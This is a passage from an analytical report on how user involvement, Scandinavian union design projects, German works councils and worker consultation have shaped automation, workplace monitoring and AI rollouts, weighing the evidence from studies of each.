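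He and King advise organisations that mainly want people to accept a system to design participation so that potential users become more psychologically involved. If an organisation wants productivity, they say participation should give developers the knowledge of the work that they lack. This is sensible advice for an organisation that does both, but a manager who follows only the part about acceptance could end up holding workshops that contribute nothing to the software's development.

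*A Systematic Review on the Relationship between User Involvement and System Success* (Bano and Zowghi, 2014) covers 87 empirical studies published between 1980 and 2012. According to the abstract, 52 studies found that user involvement made a positive contribution, 12 found a negative one and 23 were uncertain. The body of the article gives 59, 7 and 21, as does an earlier version of the review, *User involvement in software development and system success*. The positive share is therefore 60% or 68%, depending on which count is right. In two older reviews, it was only 36% (22 studies up to 1981) and 37% (19 studies from 1982 to 1992).

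The rise could mean that companies became better at involving users, that researchers became better at detecting the benefits, or that positive results became easier to publish. Counting studies cannot show which explanation is right, and it gives a study of 20 people the same weight as one of 2,000. Bano and Zowghi chose not to break down their main result by how projects involved users or how researchers measured success, so a project that halved errors and one that merely pleased its users would both count as positive.

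They argue that the choice of research method affected the results, and point out that 31 of the 59 favourable studies (53%) were surveys. But surveys also made up 46 of all 87 studies (53%), so by these counts they were no more likely than other methods to favour user involvement. Surveys could still be biased, since the other methods may have problems of their own, but dropping the surveys would leave the favourable share about the same.

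Bano and Zowghi's review found no generally accepted answer on how much user involvement works best. It quotes a scale by the information-systems researchers Blake Ives and Margrethe Olson, which runs from no involvement to strong control, where users may pay for the development out of their own budgets. Just above no involvement is "symbolic involvement", in which developers ask for users' input and ignore it. The review also found no compelling evidence about when users should take part, although many researchers recommend the early stages, when designers are still working out what the system has to do.

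### Why satisfied users prove little

User satisfaction is the most common measure of success in this research. Bano and Zowghi explain that researchers turned to it because many of a system's costs and benefits are intangible, which makes its financial return hard to calculate. Their table of the benefits of involving users lists satisfaction in 23 studies, a better understanding of users' requirements in 20 and better software quality in 16.

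A rise in satisfaction fits both accounts, and it can also mislead about quality. Suppose a payroll program gets 4% of payslips wrong. After a series of workshops, the error rate is unchanged, but the clerks' average rating of the program has risen from 5 to 7 out of 10. At another firm, workshops halve the error rate to 2%, but the rating stays at 5 because the extra checks slow the clerks down. Judged by satisfaction alone, the first project would look like a success and the second a failure, even though only the second made employees' payslips more accurate.

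Satisfaction also depends on what people expected. The same review lists more realistic expectations as a benefit of involvement, and this is a real benefit, since a clerk who understands why a feature is impossible will spend less time frustrated by its absence. But satisfaction can then rise because the clerk expects less. And when people report how much say they had and rate the system in the same questionnaire, those on good terms with their employer may answer both generously.

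Usage is no better a measure when people have to use the system, as payroll clerks usually do. Error rates, task times and the number of corrections after launch are harder to collect, but they do not improve just because people feel listened to. They are most informative when measured among colleagues who took no part.

Bano and Zowghi's tables also list lower resistance as a benefit for management, achieved by giving users the dignity of knowing that they matter to the system. The tables list as a problem that developers may manipulate users into accepting a system that does not meet their needs. The same workshop could fit either entry, depending on whether the developers changed anything afterwards.

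### Participation with a union behind it

In most companies, management decides which users take part and what they may discuss. Scandinavian researchers tried to change that by working for trade unions, and their approach became known as participatory design. According to Bano and Zowghi, it defines users as only the workers whom a system affects, while Joint Application Development, an American method of the same era, also includes their managers.

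At the start of the 1970s, the Norwegian Iron and Metal Workers' Union set up a project on computers with Kristen Nygaard, co-inventor of the programming language Simula. Researchers were originally going to study computer systems and write reports for the union, but Nygaard's team dropped this plan because reports alone would not make members any better at arguing with management. The team decided instead that any action the union took, with the project's help, to gain more influence over computers at work would count as a result. Union members at several factories then examined the systems their employers used to plan and control production, and worked out what they wanted from those systems.

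The project produced teaching material for union courses and led to what Norwegians called data agreements, but it did not produce a better production-planning program. Local unions and employers signed the first of these agreements in 1974, and the national confederations of unions and employers followed with a general agreement in 1975. Employers had to tell employees about planned computer systems early and in language that non-specialists could follow. Employees could elect their own representative, often called a data shop steward, to deal with these systems. In 1977 Norway's Working Environment Act gave employees a legal right to be informed about the systems used to plan and carry out their work, and to take part in designing them.

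The agreements gave unions a better chance to object in time, but they did not create alternatives. By the time a union saw a system, the employer was usually choosing among products that suppliers had designed to suit managers. Researchers on similar union projects in Sweden and Denmark found the same problem, and some of them concluded that unions needed to help design the technology itself.

In the UTOPIA project, which ran from 1981 to 1985, Swedish and Danish researchers worked with the Nordic Graphic Workers' Union on tools for laying out newspaper pages and processing images. Computers were then threatening typographers' jobs and skills. Typographers could not easily comment on a written specification for a machine that nobody had built, so the researchers made mock-ups from materials such as cardboard and paper. The typographers acted out their work with the mock-ups and showed where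 the design went wrong. This put the knowledge account into practice, because skilled workers corrected the design while it was still easy to change.

The Swedish company Liber drew on this work for a newspaper system called TIPS, which it tested at the Stockholm newspaper *Aftonbladet*. TIPS never became a commercial success, but the methods (mock-ups, early prototypes and design workshops with users) are now routine in software companies, most of which design without union involvement.

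In the early 1990s, the American sociologist Philip Kraft and the Danish information-systems researcher Jørgen Bansler argued that foreign admirers had mistaken a few research projects for normal Scandinavian practice. They thought the projects had little effect on how ordinary companies introduced computers. The agreements gave workers rights to information and consultation, but managers kept the power to decide. Morten Kyng, a Danish computer scientist who had worked on UTOPIA, replied that Kraft and Bansler were judging the projects by too pure a standard. The projects were meant to give unions knowledge and resources to use in later conflicts, and he considered the laws, the agreements and the new design methods real achievements.

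Kraft and Bansler are more convincing on whether software in the average workplace changed, because the projects' defenders could point to few systems that were different as a result. Kyng's reply is stronger on the agreements. A right to early information may have stopped unpopular plans before anyone recorded them, but the projects were not set up to compare factories with and without an agreement. Union backing clearly put workers in a stronger position to ask for changes, but the Scandinavian record does not show that they got better software.

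### What carries over to AI

The knowledge account probably applies best to AI. A company can now let staff try an AI system on their own cases before it signs a contract, which is far easier than building a cardboard mock-up of a newspaper office. Nurses could collect 50 difficult weeks from old rosters, with sick leave, school holidays and a colleague who cannot work nights, and see how many a scheduling tool handles properly. This would turn their knowledge into a test that the hospital could repeat whenever the tool changes.

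It is less clear who would fix the failures. Most employers buy AI systems from suppliers, and many of those suppliers build on another company's model. The Norwegian agreements bound employers, who in the 1970s could often change a system they ran themselves. A hospital today may be able to adjust a few settings or refuse to buy, but it cannot retrain the model. The UTOPIA project dealt with this problem by working directly with a supplier, which took several years, a union covering a whole trade, and a company willing to cooperate. Sloane and colleagues doubt that companies selling machine learning products could manage such a partnership.

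Another difference is that a supplier can replace the model behind an AI tool overnight, so what the staff tested in March may behave differently in June. The advice to involve users early assumes that a system is more or less finished when people start to use it. If the tool changes after that, early consultation will have influenced a system that no longer exists. An agreement for such a tool would need to cover updates, for example by requiring notice of a new model and time to rerun the staff's test cases before it goes live.

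The largest difference concerns people who never use the system. Payroll clerks and typographers used the software they helped design, so a program that suited them suited at least some of the people it affected. When a program picks benefit claims for investigation, its users are the caseworkers, not the claimants. Caseworkers can explain what makes a claim look suspicious, but they are less likely to know that a claimant's income appears to jump every December because of seasonal work, or how long a family can manage while an investigation holds up its payments. A tool designed with caseworkers alone could therefore wrongly flag the same claimants every winter.

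## What do co-determination rights change when firms automate?

The data agreements that Norwegian unions signed in the 1970s gave workers early information about new systems, but managers kept the power to decide. German law goes further by giving employees' representatives co-determination on some matters, which means management cannot lawfully decide those matters alone. Germany also has one of the highest densities of industrial robots in the world, so its factories are a good place to see whether workers fare better when their representatives can delay a plan as well as comment on it.

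### Who elects a works council, and what it has to agree to

Germany's *Works Constitution Act* (2001) lets employees elect a works council in any workplace that normally has at least five permanent staff. Everyone aged 16 or over can vote, including agency workers on assignments of more than three months, but the system excludes senior executives. Candidates must be at least 18 and have worked there for six months. Elections take place every four years by secret ballot. The council has one member in the smallest workplaces and 35 in those with 7,001 to 9,000 employees.

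A German workplace gets a works council only if somebody starts the first election, for instance three employees who call a meeting, and in most small workplaces nobody does. Findeisen, Dauth and Schlenker (2025) report in *Organized Labor Versus Robots?* that 41% of German workers had a works council in 2015. The share was 9% in workplaces with 5 to 50 employees and 89% in those with more than 500. Coverage has been shrinking for decades. By 2024 only one private-sector employee in three had a council, according to Budde, Dohmen and colleagues (2025) in *Mitbestimmung wirkt*.

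The works council's powers depend on the decision. Covington's *Works Council Rights in AI Implementation Projects* (2026), a law firm's guide for employers, covers the main cases.

| Decision | What the employer must do | If the two sides disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Buying new equipment or an AI system | Inform the council while the plans are still open, and consult it about the effects on staff | The employer decides |
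| Reorganising the workplace on a large scale | Negotiate over the change, and agree a "social plan" that compensates staff who lose out | The employer decides on the change, but the council can enforce a social plan |
| Introducing technology able to monitor staff | Reach agreement before using it | A conciliation committee decides |
| Setting criteria for choosing whom to make redundant | Reach agreement before using them | A conciliation committee decides |

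When a works council has to assess an AI system, the Act presumes that it needs an expert, and the employer pays for one. The council can therefore get an independent check on what management or a supplier tells it, which the workers at Harwood could not.

Courts apply the rule on monitoring much more broadly than its wording suggests. The Act refers to devices "designed to monitor" employees, but the courts include any device that could monitor them, whatever the employer intends. Ius Laboris, an alliance of employment law firms, reports that courts have applied the rule to an Outlook calendar and an Excel spreadsheet. Luther, a German law firm, complains that the rule therefore covers every piece of software and that some councils obstruct projects just to exercise their rights.

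Works councils do not usually seem to obstruct management. Schneider, Stettes and Vogel, writing for an employer-backed research institute, found that over 90% of managements in 2018 either agreed with their works council from the start or negotiated a joint solution. That figure includes both councils that won large concessions and councils that went along with management, so it is better evidence that the two sides usually reach agreement than that councils influence decisions.

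The council cannot stop an employer from buying a welding robot that records nothing about its operator (the top row of the table), but software that logs how many parts each operator feeds to the robot needs the council's agreement. The council can also use its consent rights on other matters to bargain over the robot. A company that needs its consent for weekend shifts or a new time-recording program has a reason to listen about the robot too. Findeisen and colleagues make this point about pay, where councils have no right to bargain but employers still have an incentive to cooperate.

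### What happens in a deadlock

If the hypothetical hospital were a German company with a works council, it would need the council's agreement to use its scheduling tool, because the tool distributes working hours and could show managers who is often late. The council might ask for two weeks' notice of every shift and a ban on using the tool's records to discipline staff.

If the talks fail, either side can take the dispute to a conciliation committee. The employer and the council each appoint the same number of members and together choose a neutral chair. If they can't agree on one, a labour court appoints the chair. The members first vote without the chair. If they tie, they discuss the matter again and the chair votes too. The committee must give due regard to the interests of both the business and the employees, and its award replaces the missing agreement. Either side has two weeks to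 challenge the award in court for exceeding the committee's powers. The employer pays for all of this, including the chair's fee.

The council therefore has no absolute veto, since the chair can side with the employer and impose a tool the council dislikes. In Arnstein's terms this is closer to partnership. But the council can stop the hospital from going ahead until the dispute is resolved. If managers switch the tool on anyway, the council can ask a labour court for an injunction to block the rollout or suspend a system already in use. According to Covington, a court may also decide that employees did not have to follow instructions based on the system. A long delay is expensive, so the hospital might agree to the two weeks' notice before anyone calls a committee.

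Once signed, the agreement binds the employer directly. Either side can normally end it with three months' notice, but terms on matters that a conciliation committee could decide stay in force until a new agreement replaces them. A hospital could not avoid those terms by letting the agreement run out.

Some of this may change. Covington's guide, which describes the law as of July 2026, says Germany's governing coalition wants to make it easier and faster for employers to introduce AI while respecting co-determination. It expects employers' associations and unions to work out proposals.

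### What happened to workers when the robots arrived

Findeisen and colleagues studied works councils during automation by combining an annual survey of about 15,000 German workplaces with social security records. The 2019 survey asked about robots, and the researchers used the answers to identify plants that had installed their first robots between 2015 and 2018. The social security records show workers' jobs and wages, so the researchers could follow people after they left a plant.

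The researchers tried to match each production worker in a plant that adopted robots with a similar worker in a plant that had never used them. Matched workers had the same sex, contract type, broad occupation and industry, and similar pay, experience and plant size. Either both plants had a works council or neither did. The final sample contained 17,721 workers in 718 plants. All had been at their plant for at least two years before the robots came, so the sample excluded specialists hired to run the robots.

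The researchers then compared how much robots changed a worker's chance of staying in plants with a council and in plants without one. The difference is their estimate of a council's effect.

On average, 12% of the workers had left their plant three years later. In plants with councils, workers whose employer had adopted robots were about 4 percentage points more likely to stay than similar workers whose employer had not. Robot adoption brought no such gain in plants without a council. Robots can make jobs more secure because firms that adopt them often grow, and councils seem to have directed more of the resulting work to existing workers.

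Most workers who left plants without a council found other jobs, so robots reduced the chance of having any job by only about 1 percentage point after three years for workers in those plants. For those aged 55 and over, the drop was around 3 points, and the estimated benefit of having a council was about 2 points. These figures count anyone who worked at least one day in the year as having a job, which hides shorter spells of unemployment. When the researchers counted days worked instead, older workers still benefited most from having a council.

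Councils made no difference to the average wage, but they did protect the wages of production workers in routine manual jobs, the kind that robots replace most easily. When a plant automated, these workers' wages fell if it had no council and held roughly steady if it had one, a difference of about 3.5%. Councils cannot bargain over wage rates, but they have a say in which pay grade a worker belongs to, so they can resist a downgrade. The wage figures cover only people who stayed at the plant, so they leave out those who left and took worse-paid jobs.

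The council's effect on retention appeared only where replacement workers were plentiful. Where labour was scarce, plants without councils also kept their staff, since replacing them would have been slow and expensive. Councils had the same legal rights there but made little difference, because management would have kept the workers anyway.

### Better robots, or only the ones worth buying?

Findeisen and colleagues also compared plants with and without works councils. Both had about the same number of robots per worker, but the share of robots behind a safety fence was 17 percentage points higher in plants with councils. Fenced robots tend to be large, versatile and productive, while cheaper ones often work right beside people. The researchers therefore conclude that plants with councils bought better robots rather than fewer.

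A fence is a doubtful sign of quality here because works councils have co-determination rights over accident prevention, so some may have insisted on fencing a machine that another plant would have left open. Plants with councils did report fewer robots costing under €50,000, which fits the quality explanation, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

The table compares plants with and without councils before, around and after the arrival of robots, adjusting for size, industry, age and the share of highly qualified staff.

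| Difference in plants with a council | Before | Around adoption | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of workers receiving training | 5 points higher | 15 points higher | 7 points higher |
| Value added per worker | 12% higher | 16% higher | 30% higher |
| New hires in the first half of the year | 3 fewer | 7 fewer | 4 fewer |

Only the largest figure in each row is clearly different from zero. People in simple and skilled jobs received about the same amount of extra training. The council may have pushed for it, or workers may have been more willing to learn the plant's new methods because they expected to keep their jobs.

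Training may explain part of the higher productivity, since robots are more useful when people know how to run them. Findeisen and colleagues also argue that works councils can change which robots firms buy, because a firm normally ignores what displaced workers lose. Suppose a robot costs €100,000 and saves the firm €105,000, while the workers it displaces lose €20,000 in pay before they find new jobs. The firm gains €5,000 and buys the robot, although the firm and the workers together are €15,000 worse off. If a works council makes the firm bear €10,000 of the workers' loss, through retraining or a social plan, the firm would lose €5,000 by buying the robot, so it doesn't. A robot that saves €140,000 would still be worth buying.

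Economists call a robot that displaces workers but saves little a "so-so technology". If works councils screen out such robots, the ones that remain will be more productive on average, even if the councils did nothing to improve them. So in a comparison of plants that bought robots, councils would appear to raise productivity whether they improved the robots or only screened out the weaker ones.

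Screening should also lead some plants with councils to buy no robots at all. The study found no significant difference in adoption and concludes that councils do not hinder it, but the estimate is too imprecise to support that conclusion. About 1.6% of the plants were new adopters, and having a council lowered that figure by 0.4 percentage points, with a margin of error of 0.8 points either way. Councils could therefore have done anything from preventing three quarters of the purchases to increasing them by a quarter.

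The result on productivity growth is weaker than it looks for a similar reason. After adoption, value added per worker was 30% higher in plants with councils than in plants without them. The estimated gap before adoption was 12%, but that estimate is so uncertain that the true gap could already have been 30%. The researchers tested whether each gap differed from zero but did not test whether the gap had grown.

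### Who bears the cost

In a study published by ZEW, an institute in Mannheim, plants that adopted robots kept more of their existing workers if they had a works council, but they also hired fewer new ones. Total employment did not differ between these plants and adopters without a council. Some of the jobs that councils saved therefore probably came at the expense of people who would otherwise have been hired, and who do not vote in works council elections. ZEW's *Technologisation*, a summary of the study, says that robots often bring job cuts and that works councils prevent them, which is true for existing workers but not for total employment.

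Some employees inside the plant also seem to earn less than they otherwise would. In a shorter article for *EconPol Forum*, Findeisen and colleagues write that works councils keep automation from widening inequality "by limiting earnings gains for non-production workers". These would include office and sales staff who might have earned more after a successful automation project. This is compatible with the longer paper, which finds no wage effect for the workforce as a whole, because gains for some workers can offset losses for others. Whether the limit is a cost or a fair division depends on who should share in the savings from robots, though office staff can at least vote in works council elections.

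### Plants with councils were different to begin with

Works councils were not assigned to these plants at random. Plants with councils are, on average, larger, more productive and better paying than those without, and their managers may also differ. Managers who get on well with their staff might both tolerate a council and retrain workers when robots arrive, but they might have retrained them without a council. The bias could also run the other way if workers elect councils when they expect layoffs, because councils would then be more common in plants with worse prospects.

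The matching solves only part of this problem. It pairs a worker in a plant that automated with a similar worker in a plant that did not, where both plants have councils or both lack them. This helps isolate the effect of robots, but it doesn't make plants with councils similar to plants without them. Following the same people over time removes permanent differences between the two groups, such as one group always keeping staff longer, but not differences in how the plants would have reacted to robots.

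Findeisen and colleagues tested some alternative explanations for the retention result. It held when they allowed plants of different sizes to follow different trends, and when they allowed for plants investing in buildings or computer systems in the same year, though the second check made it less precise. Workers' careers had also followed similar paths before the robots came. None of these checks measures how considerate the managers were. The pattern in slack labour markets doesn't rule out considerate management either, because that would also matter most where competitors found it easy to replace people.

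The result also depends on decisions made by managers at only about 90 plants, since 43% of the 215 surveyed plants that were new to robots had a council. The study's margins of error are probably too small, because they treat each matched pair of workers as independent, although many pairs worked in the same plant and were subject to the same decisions.

Comparing works councils with each other avoids the question of why some plants have none. The University of Bonn's *Works councils* (2025) reports that blue-collar members represent employees more effectively than white-collar members do. Findeisen and colleagues cite earlier work by the same team, which found that blue-collar representatives put particular weight on keeping existing workers. If who sits on the council affects retention, the council probably does more than reflect a friendly management. But staff elect the members, and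 may choose differently when their jobs are in danger.

### Evidence from changes in the law

Better evidence comes from laws that gave similar firms different rules. Until 1994, German stock corporations had to give workers' representatives a third of their supervisory board seats. A reform abolished this requirement for companies incorporated after August of that year but kept it for older ones. Jäger, Schoefer and Heining (2021), in *Labor in the Boardroom*, compared companies founded shortly before and after the change. The rule that applied to a company depended on its incorporation date, not on whether its managers wanted workers on the board.

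Board seats had no effect on wages or on workers' share of profits. Firms with workers on the board had 40% to 50% more capital in the long run, according to a National Bureau of Economic Research summary of the study. The reform's results did not support the common worry that owners will not buy machines if workers have more power to demand a larger share once the machines are in place.

*Voice at work* (Harju, Jäger and Schoefer, 2021) similarly found that Finnish reforms introducing or expanding workers' rights to representation had little overall effect on workers or firms. *What Does Codetermination Do?* (Jäger, Noy and Schoefer, 2022), a review of the field, concluded that the effects of works councils in particular "remain an open research question", because researchers had found too little variation in councils that firms and workers had not chosen themselves.

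These findings conflict with the robot study less than they might seem to. Workers' representatives with a third of the seats can speak at every meeting but can always be outvoted, so they have less formal power than a works council has over monitoring software. The studies also averaged over ordinary years, whereas Findeisen and colleagues looked at the moment when jobs were most at risk. The results agree on wages, since the robot study found no average effect either. Still, the studies provide little evidence that representation improves most workers' lives most of the time.

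Evidence from Italy bears more directly on technology. Italian employees gain the right to set up a representative body when their firm has more than 15 employees, and firms just above that size should otherwise resemble those just below it. Belloc, Burdin and Landini (2023), in *Advanced Technologies and Worker Voice*, found that the right had no significant effect on purchases of robots but raised purchases of advanced digital tools, such as big data analytics, by 6 percentage points. Firms above the threshold also trained more people, while hiring and departures did not change. The results vary with the method, and they describe very small firms, where a dispute over automation might involve only a few people who know each other well.

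The robot study's finding on retention is the most likely to be real. It draws on individual records from before and after the robots arrived, and it fits the law, which lets councils delay dismissals and sometimes prevent them. The finding that councils protected wages in routine jobs is plausible for the people who stayed. The findings on training, robot quality and productivity come from comparisons of fewer than 300 plants, and Findeisen and colleagues call these comparisons descriptive. Good management, rather than the councils, could explain all three. The Italian results make the link with training somewhat more believable.

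### More technology, including the kind that watches

In a 2019 survey of more than 20,000 European workplaces, Belloc, Burdin and Landini found that those with employee representatives used more robots and digital tools. This gives little support to the fear that representation drives technology away. *Robots and Worker Voice* (2020), an earlier version of their work, puts the difference at 1.4 percentage points for robots, which about 7% of workplaces used, and 3.8 points for data analytics. They warn in that paper against reading these figures as effects of representation.

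German evidence on digital technology is less favourable. Belloc and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Genz and others that found plants with works councils used it less, except where many employees did physically demanding work. Schneider and colleagues found no significant connection between works councils and digitalisation. About 10% of highly digitalised companies had a council, almost the same share as among less digitalised ones.

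Monitoring is a harder case because works councils have more power over it than over any other technology. Belloc, Burdin and colleagues (2023) found in *Contested Transparency* that European workplaces with employee representatives were more likely to use data analytics to monitor performance. The result also held when they compared workplaces just above and just below the sizes at which national laws grant representation.

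Their explanation is that representatives negotiate limits on what the employer may do with the data. The limits make monitoring less useful to the employer, but staff also resent it less and work more willingly under it. If the second effect is larger, an employer with a works council will monitor more than one without. Some monitored employees may be protected against misuse of their data, while others may only be more willing to be watched because their representatives approved it. The survey asked managers whether they monitored performance this way, but not what limits they had agreed to.

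## What happens when workers have a say over AI at their workplace?

Researchers would have to compare an AI system before and after workers had their say to find out whether representatives win real limits on monitoring, and few have done so. Researchers know more about how often representatives take part and whether staff accept the result. Some of the most detailed figures come from Germany.

### How often works councils take part

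*The Growing Use of AI in the Workplace* (Krzywdzinski and Wotschack, 2026) reports two telephone surveys for the Weizenbaum Institute, a publicly funded research centre in Berlin. The surveys covered 385 German companies in 2024 and 440 in 2025, and 160 companies took part in both. All had a works council and at least 50 employees, and the researchers concentrated on industries where AI was likely to be useful. They interviewed a manager at every company and a works council member at a little over half.

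In 2025, 53% of the councils said they were involved in introducing new technology at their company, 44% in monitoring its use, and 35% in planning it. So at least 18% were involved in introducing technology they had no part in planning. By the introduction stage, a company has usually picked a supplier and decided which tasks the software will do and what data it will collect. The council can still ask for training and rules on use, but it is probably too late to ask for a different product.

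These figures are low given the councils' legal rights to information and consent. The wording of the question may explain part of the gap, since a council that only received a notice might not call that involvement. The question also covered new technology in general, some of which needs no agreement. But Krzywdzinski and Wotschack conclude that in about half of the companies, councils repeatedly have to fight even for rights the law guarantees them. Typical disputes there concern how long a pilot project may last, whether the council can bring in an outside expert, and what managers may do with performance data.

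| German companies with a works council | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies using AI in regular operations | 50% | 62% |
| Council members who got enough information from management to understand the AI in use | 25% | 37% |
| Council members with enough opportunities for training | 42% | 57% |
| Councils that had done nothing to build up expertise on AI | 70% | 51% |
| Councils that had used their right to an outside expert on AI | 16% | 17% |
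| Companies with an agreement specifically on AI | 4 | 31 |

Councils were better informed in 2025 but not significantly more involved. They did sign more AI agreements. Among companies that took part in both surveys, the number with an agreement rose from 2 to 12, so a change in the sample doesn't explain the whole increase. Still, the researchers found only 31 agreements among the 233 councils they interviewed, and an agreement that bans managers from using AI to rate employees would count the same as one that only settles who can have a chatbot account.

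The share of council members reporting a dispute with management over what counts as AI rose from 22% to 28%. One reason may be that the company could avoid paying for the council's expert if a manager calls a scheduling program "ordinary software".

All of these companies had a works council. Most private-sector employees in Germany do not, so they probably have less say than the survey suggests.

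### Why greater acceptance is not evidence of influence

In the 2024 survey, employees accepted AI more readily in companies where the works council was involved. The councils may have got better systems for their colleagues, but there are several other explanations.

One problem is that the researchers asked managers and council members, rather than employees, how well staff accepted AI. In 2025, 25% of managers thought acceptance was high or very high, compared with 40% of council members. Council members also supplied the information on involvement, so a council chair who is proud of having negotiated a rollout could easily overestimate both the council's role and how much everyone likes the outcome.

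Companies also differ in ways that affect both answers. Acceptance was higher in information technology and finance than in manufacturing, and where more employees had degrees. Cooperation with the council was somewhat more common in larger companies. A bank with a highly educated workforce might therefore have both an involved council and contented staff, even if the council changed nothing about the AI.

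Involvement and acceptance may also go together because managers involve the council where they expect no trouble. Suppose a company buys a translation tool that everybody wants and, a few months later, a program that ranks employees by speed. Managers have good reason to involve the council early on the translation tool and to put off an awkward conversation about the ranking.

The change between the two surveys is further evidence against a simple link between involvement and acceptance. The share of managers who saw high acceptance rose from 15% to 25%, and the share of council members from 28% to 40%, while involvement stayed about the same. Krzywdzinski and Wotschack suggest that people had got used to AI by using chatbots in their private lives. The new agreements may have helped, but they covered too few companies to explain a rise of this size unless nearly every one of them won over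 a sceptical workforce.

Even if involvement increased acceptance, that would not show that workers had any influence. The experiments on voice found that just being asked can change people's attitudes, and the survey did not record what the software would have done if the council had not been involved.

The survey has some information about who gained from AI. Among companies that used AI and saw productivity gains, 82% of managers said they put the time saved into better products and fewer errors, 70% said they had reduced overtime, 47% that they had made work less intense, and 40% that they had cut staff. These answers are encouraging, but they come from managers describing their own decisions. Every company surveyed also had a council, so we can't tell whether companies without one cut more jobs and less overtime.

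Some companies dropped AI tools after a pilot, including 40 in IT and 21 in human resources. Krzywdzinski and Wotschack attribute this to inflated expectations and benefits that never appeared. If they are right, the companies would have dropped the tools whether or not staff objected, so these cases aren't evidence that workers' objections succeeded.

*The impact of AI on the workplace* (Lane, Williams and Broecke, 2023) reports surveys by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) of 5,334 workers and 2,053 employers in manufacturing and finance in seven countries. Workers generally said AI had improved their performance and working conditions, and those whose employers consulted staff or trained them to work with AI tended to report better outcomes.

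This is still a correlation. Employers who consult their staff may also pay better, choose less intrusive tools and give people more time to learn them. The link with training makes this more likely, because employers who consult well often train well too. The surveys date from early 2022, before ChatGPT, so most workers were describing more specialised systems than the chatbots German employees later got used to.

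### An experiment with three German manufacturers

Another OECD study, *Exploring win-win outcomes of algorithmic management* (Milanez, 2025), directly examined whether consultation can change a system. In a laboratory experiment at three German manufacturing companies, researchers simulated an algorithmic management system, which is software that takes over some of a manager's tasks, such as assigning work and checking progress. They altered the simulation in ways that affected productivity and the quality of the workers' jobs.

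Workers, managers and works council representatives discussed how the system should operate and agreed on a design. They judged that it improved the jobs while keeping the system's productivity gains. Consultation can therefore change the system itself as well as improve morale, at least when the design can still be changed and managers take part.

The result on productivity is much weaker than it sounds, because it was the participants' own assessment, and they had good reason to think well of a design they had just negotiated. To find out whether output held up, a company would have to run the original and agreed versions on similar production lines for some months and count what each line made. Aloisi and De Stefano's *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table* (2026) leaves the fact that participants judged productivity themselves out of its list of key points, which says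 the experiment found that consultation "preserved productivity gains".

Managers can also make concessions more easily in a simulation, because they lose nothing if they agree to slow the pace of work by 5% and misjudge the effect. In a real factory, the same concession could delay deliveries, and their superiors would want an explanation. Milanez is cautious about generalizing the findings and calls for studies with more participants and in other industries and countries.

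Managers may overlook a "win-win" design because they don't know what makes the work tiring. A program might, for example, send the same person to the heaviest station four times in a morning, which would cost the company almost nothing to fix. Payroll clerks and typographers brought the same kind of knowledge about their work to older software. Consultation should work well for problems like this, because both sides want the same solution once somebody has pointed it out.

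Giving workers a say will probably work less well where one side's gain is the other's loss. If software lets a company run the same shift with nine people instead of ten, the company hopes to save money by cutting the tenth person's job. The three companies in the experiment also had works councils with legal rights, and everyone there would have known it. An employer without such a council could hold the same discussion and then pick whichever design it liked, so the experiment is weak evidence that voluntary consultation works.

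### Call centres in Britain and Germany

British call centres show what can happen when the discussion comes later. In *AI Now Scores Every Call, and Workers Cannot See the Rules*, Pannini and Benassi (2026) found that 81.3% of respondents in telecoms and finance call centres worked under constant voice recording. Sentiment analysis software typically used the recordings to score the emotional tone of calls. Union representatives told the researchers these scores could change the variable part of a worker's pay by up to 40%. For someone with £300 a month of variable pay, that would be £120.

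Workers said their scores dropped without explanation, and feared that the software gave them lower scores because of their accent or tone. Employers often consulted workers' representatives only after deciding to adopt the software, and gave them little say over how scores affected pay or discipline. These decisions mattered most to staff, because a wrong score does little harm unless someone acts on it.

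Workers felt less negative about the software where they could challenge a score and a manager could correct it. Some of this is only a change in attitude, but workers who challenge a score successfully also get back the money they lost because of it. Being able to challenge scores gives workers a say once the software is running and they know what it gets wrong, whereas in a consultation before the launch they have to guess.

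Challenging scores one at a time doesn't fix the software, though. If it misreads a Glasgow accent, every Glaswegian worker has to keep appealing, and some will not bother. A manager who sees 60 successful appeals from the same 15 people could identify the problem, but only if the company keeps a record of appeals and makes somebody responsible for reading it. Union representatives would have a much stronger case for changing the software if they could also see that record.

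The German company Deutsche Telekom also runs call centres with software that can record and analyse what employees do. Virginia Doellgast and colleagues describe how its works councils have used their right to a say over monitoring to negotiate limits on individual data. Such limits make an important difference even if the company buys the same software as its British competitors, because managers might then see averages for a team instead of a ranking of every person in it.

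The contrast fits the difference in legal rights. German works councils can hold up monitoring software until the employer agrees to terms, whereas British unions usually depend on their bargaining strength. But the companies also differ in other ways. Deutsche Telekom used to be state-owned and still has a strong union, so its councils may have got better terms than councils with the same rights could get at a German call centre with few union members.

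The limits could also have drawbacks, such as making it harder for managers to spot someone who is struggling and needs training. They might also benefit the company. In an exploratory analysis of European workplaces, Burdin and colleagues found that employers who used digital monitoring also reported more improvements to their processes. The link was strongest in workplaces with employee representatives and many jobs that involved solving unfamiliar problems. This fits the idea that agreed limits make staff more willing to be monitored, but it is just as possible that innovative companies buy more software of every kind.

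### Losing control without being watched

Limits on data do not solve every problem that software causes at work. *Between control and participation* (Krzywdzinski, 2024) criticizes research on algorithmic management for focusing mostly on gig-work platforms and tending to assume that managers want the software for monitoring and discipline. In the logistics and manufacturing case it examines, workers lost control over their work even though surveillance was not the aim.

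A works council that asks only about data protection can get everything it asks for and still miss workers' loss of control over how they do their jobs. For example, a warehouse worker who used to decide the order in which to collect 20 items might now follow instructions from a headset. Even if the company only wants shorter routes and deletes all data about individuals every evening, the worker has lost one of the few decisions in the job, along with the chance to leave the heavy boxes until last.

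German works councils could make their consent to such a program conditional on terms unrelated to data, such as letting workers reorder their tasks or refuse instructions that make no sense. But the councils have to think to ask for such terms, which is harder when management brings them in after choosing the software.

Some councils are aware of the problem. In the Weizenbaum surveys, council members were somewhat more likely than managers to expect AI to make individual performance more visible and reduce employees' freedom to make decisions. They were also less likely to say that it raised productivity (62%, compared with 76% of managers).

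*Building Worker Voice and Power in AI Decisions* (2026) compares attempts by works councils at three German information and communications technology companies to influence their employers' choice and use of AI tools. All German councils work under the same law, so legal rights alone cannot explain why some achieve more than others. The differences may come from a council's technical knowledge, its union's support or how early it got involved.

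### Terms that unions bargained for

American law does not provide for works councils, so workers' influence over AI depends mainly on what unions can win in a contract. In the best-known example, the Writers Guild of America asked film and television studios for limits on AI during negotiations in early 2023. By the guild's account, the studios refused and offered annual meetings to discuss advances in technology. The writers went on strike for 148 days, partly over pay and staffing, and won binding terms on AI.

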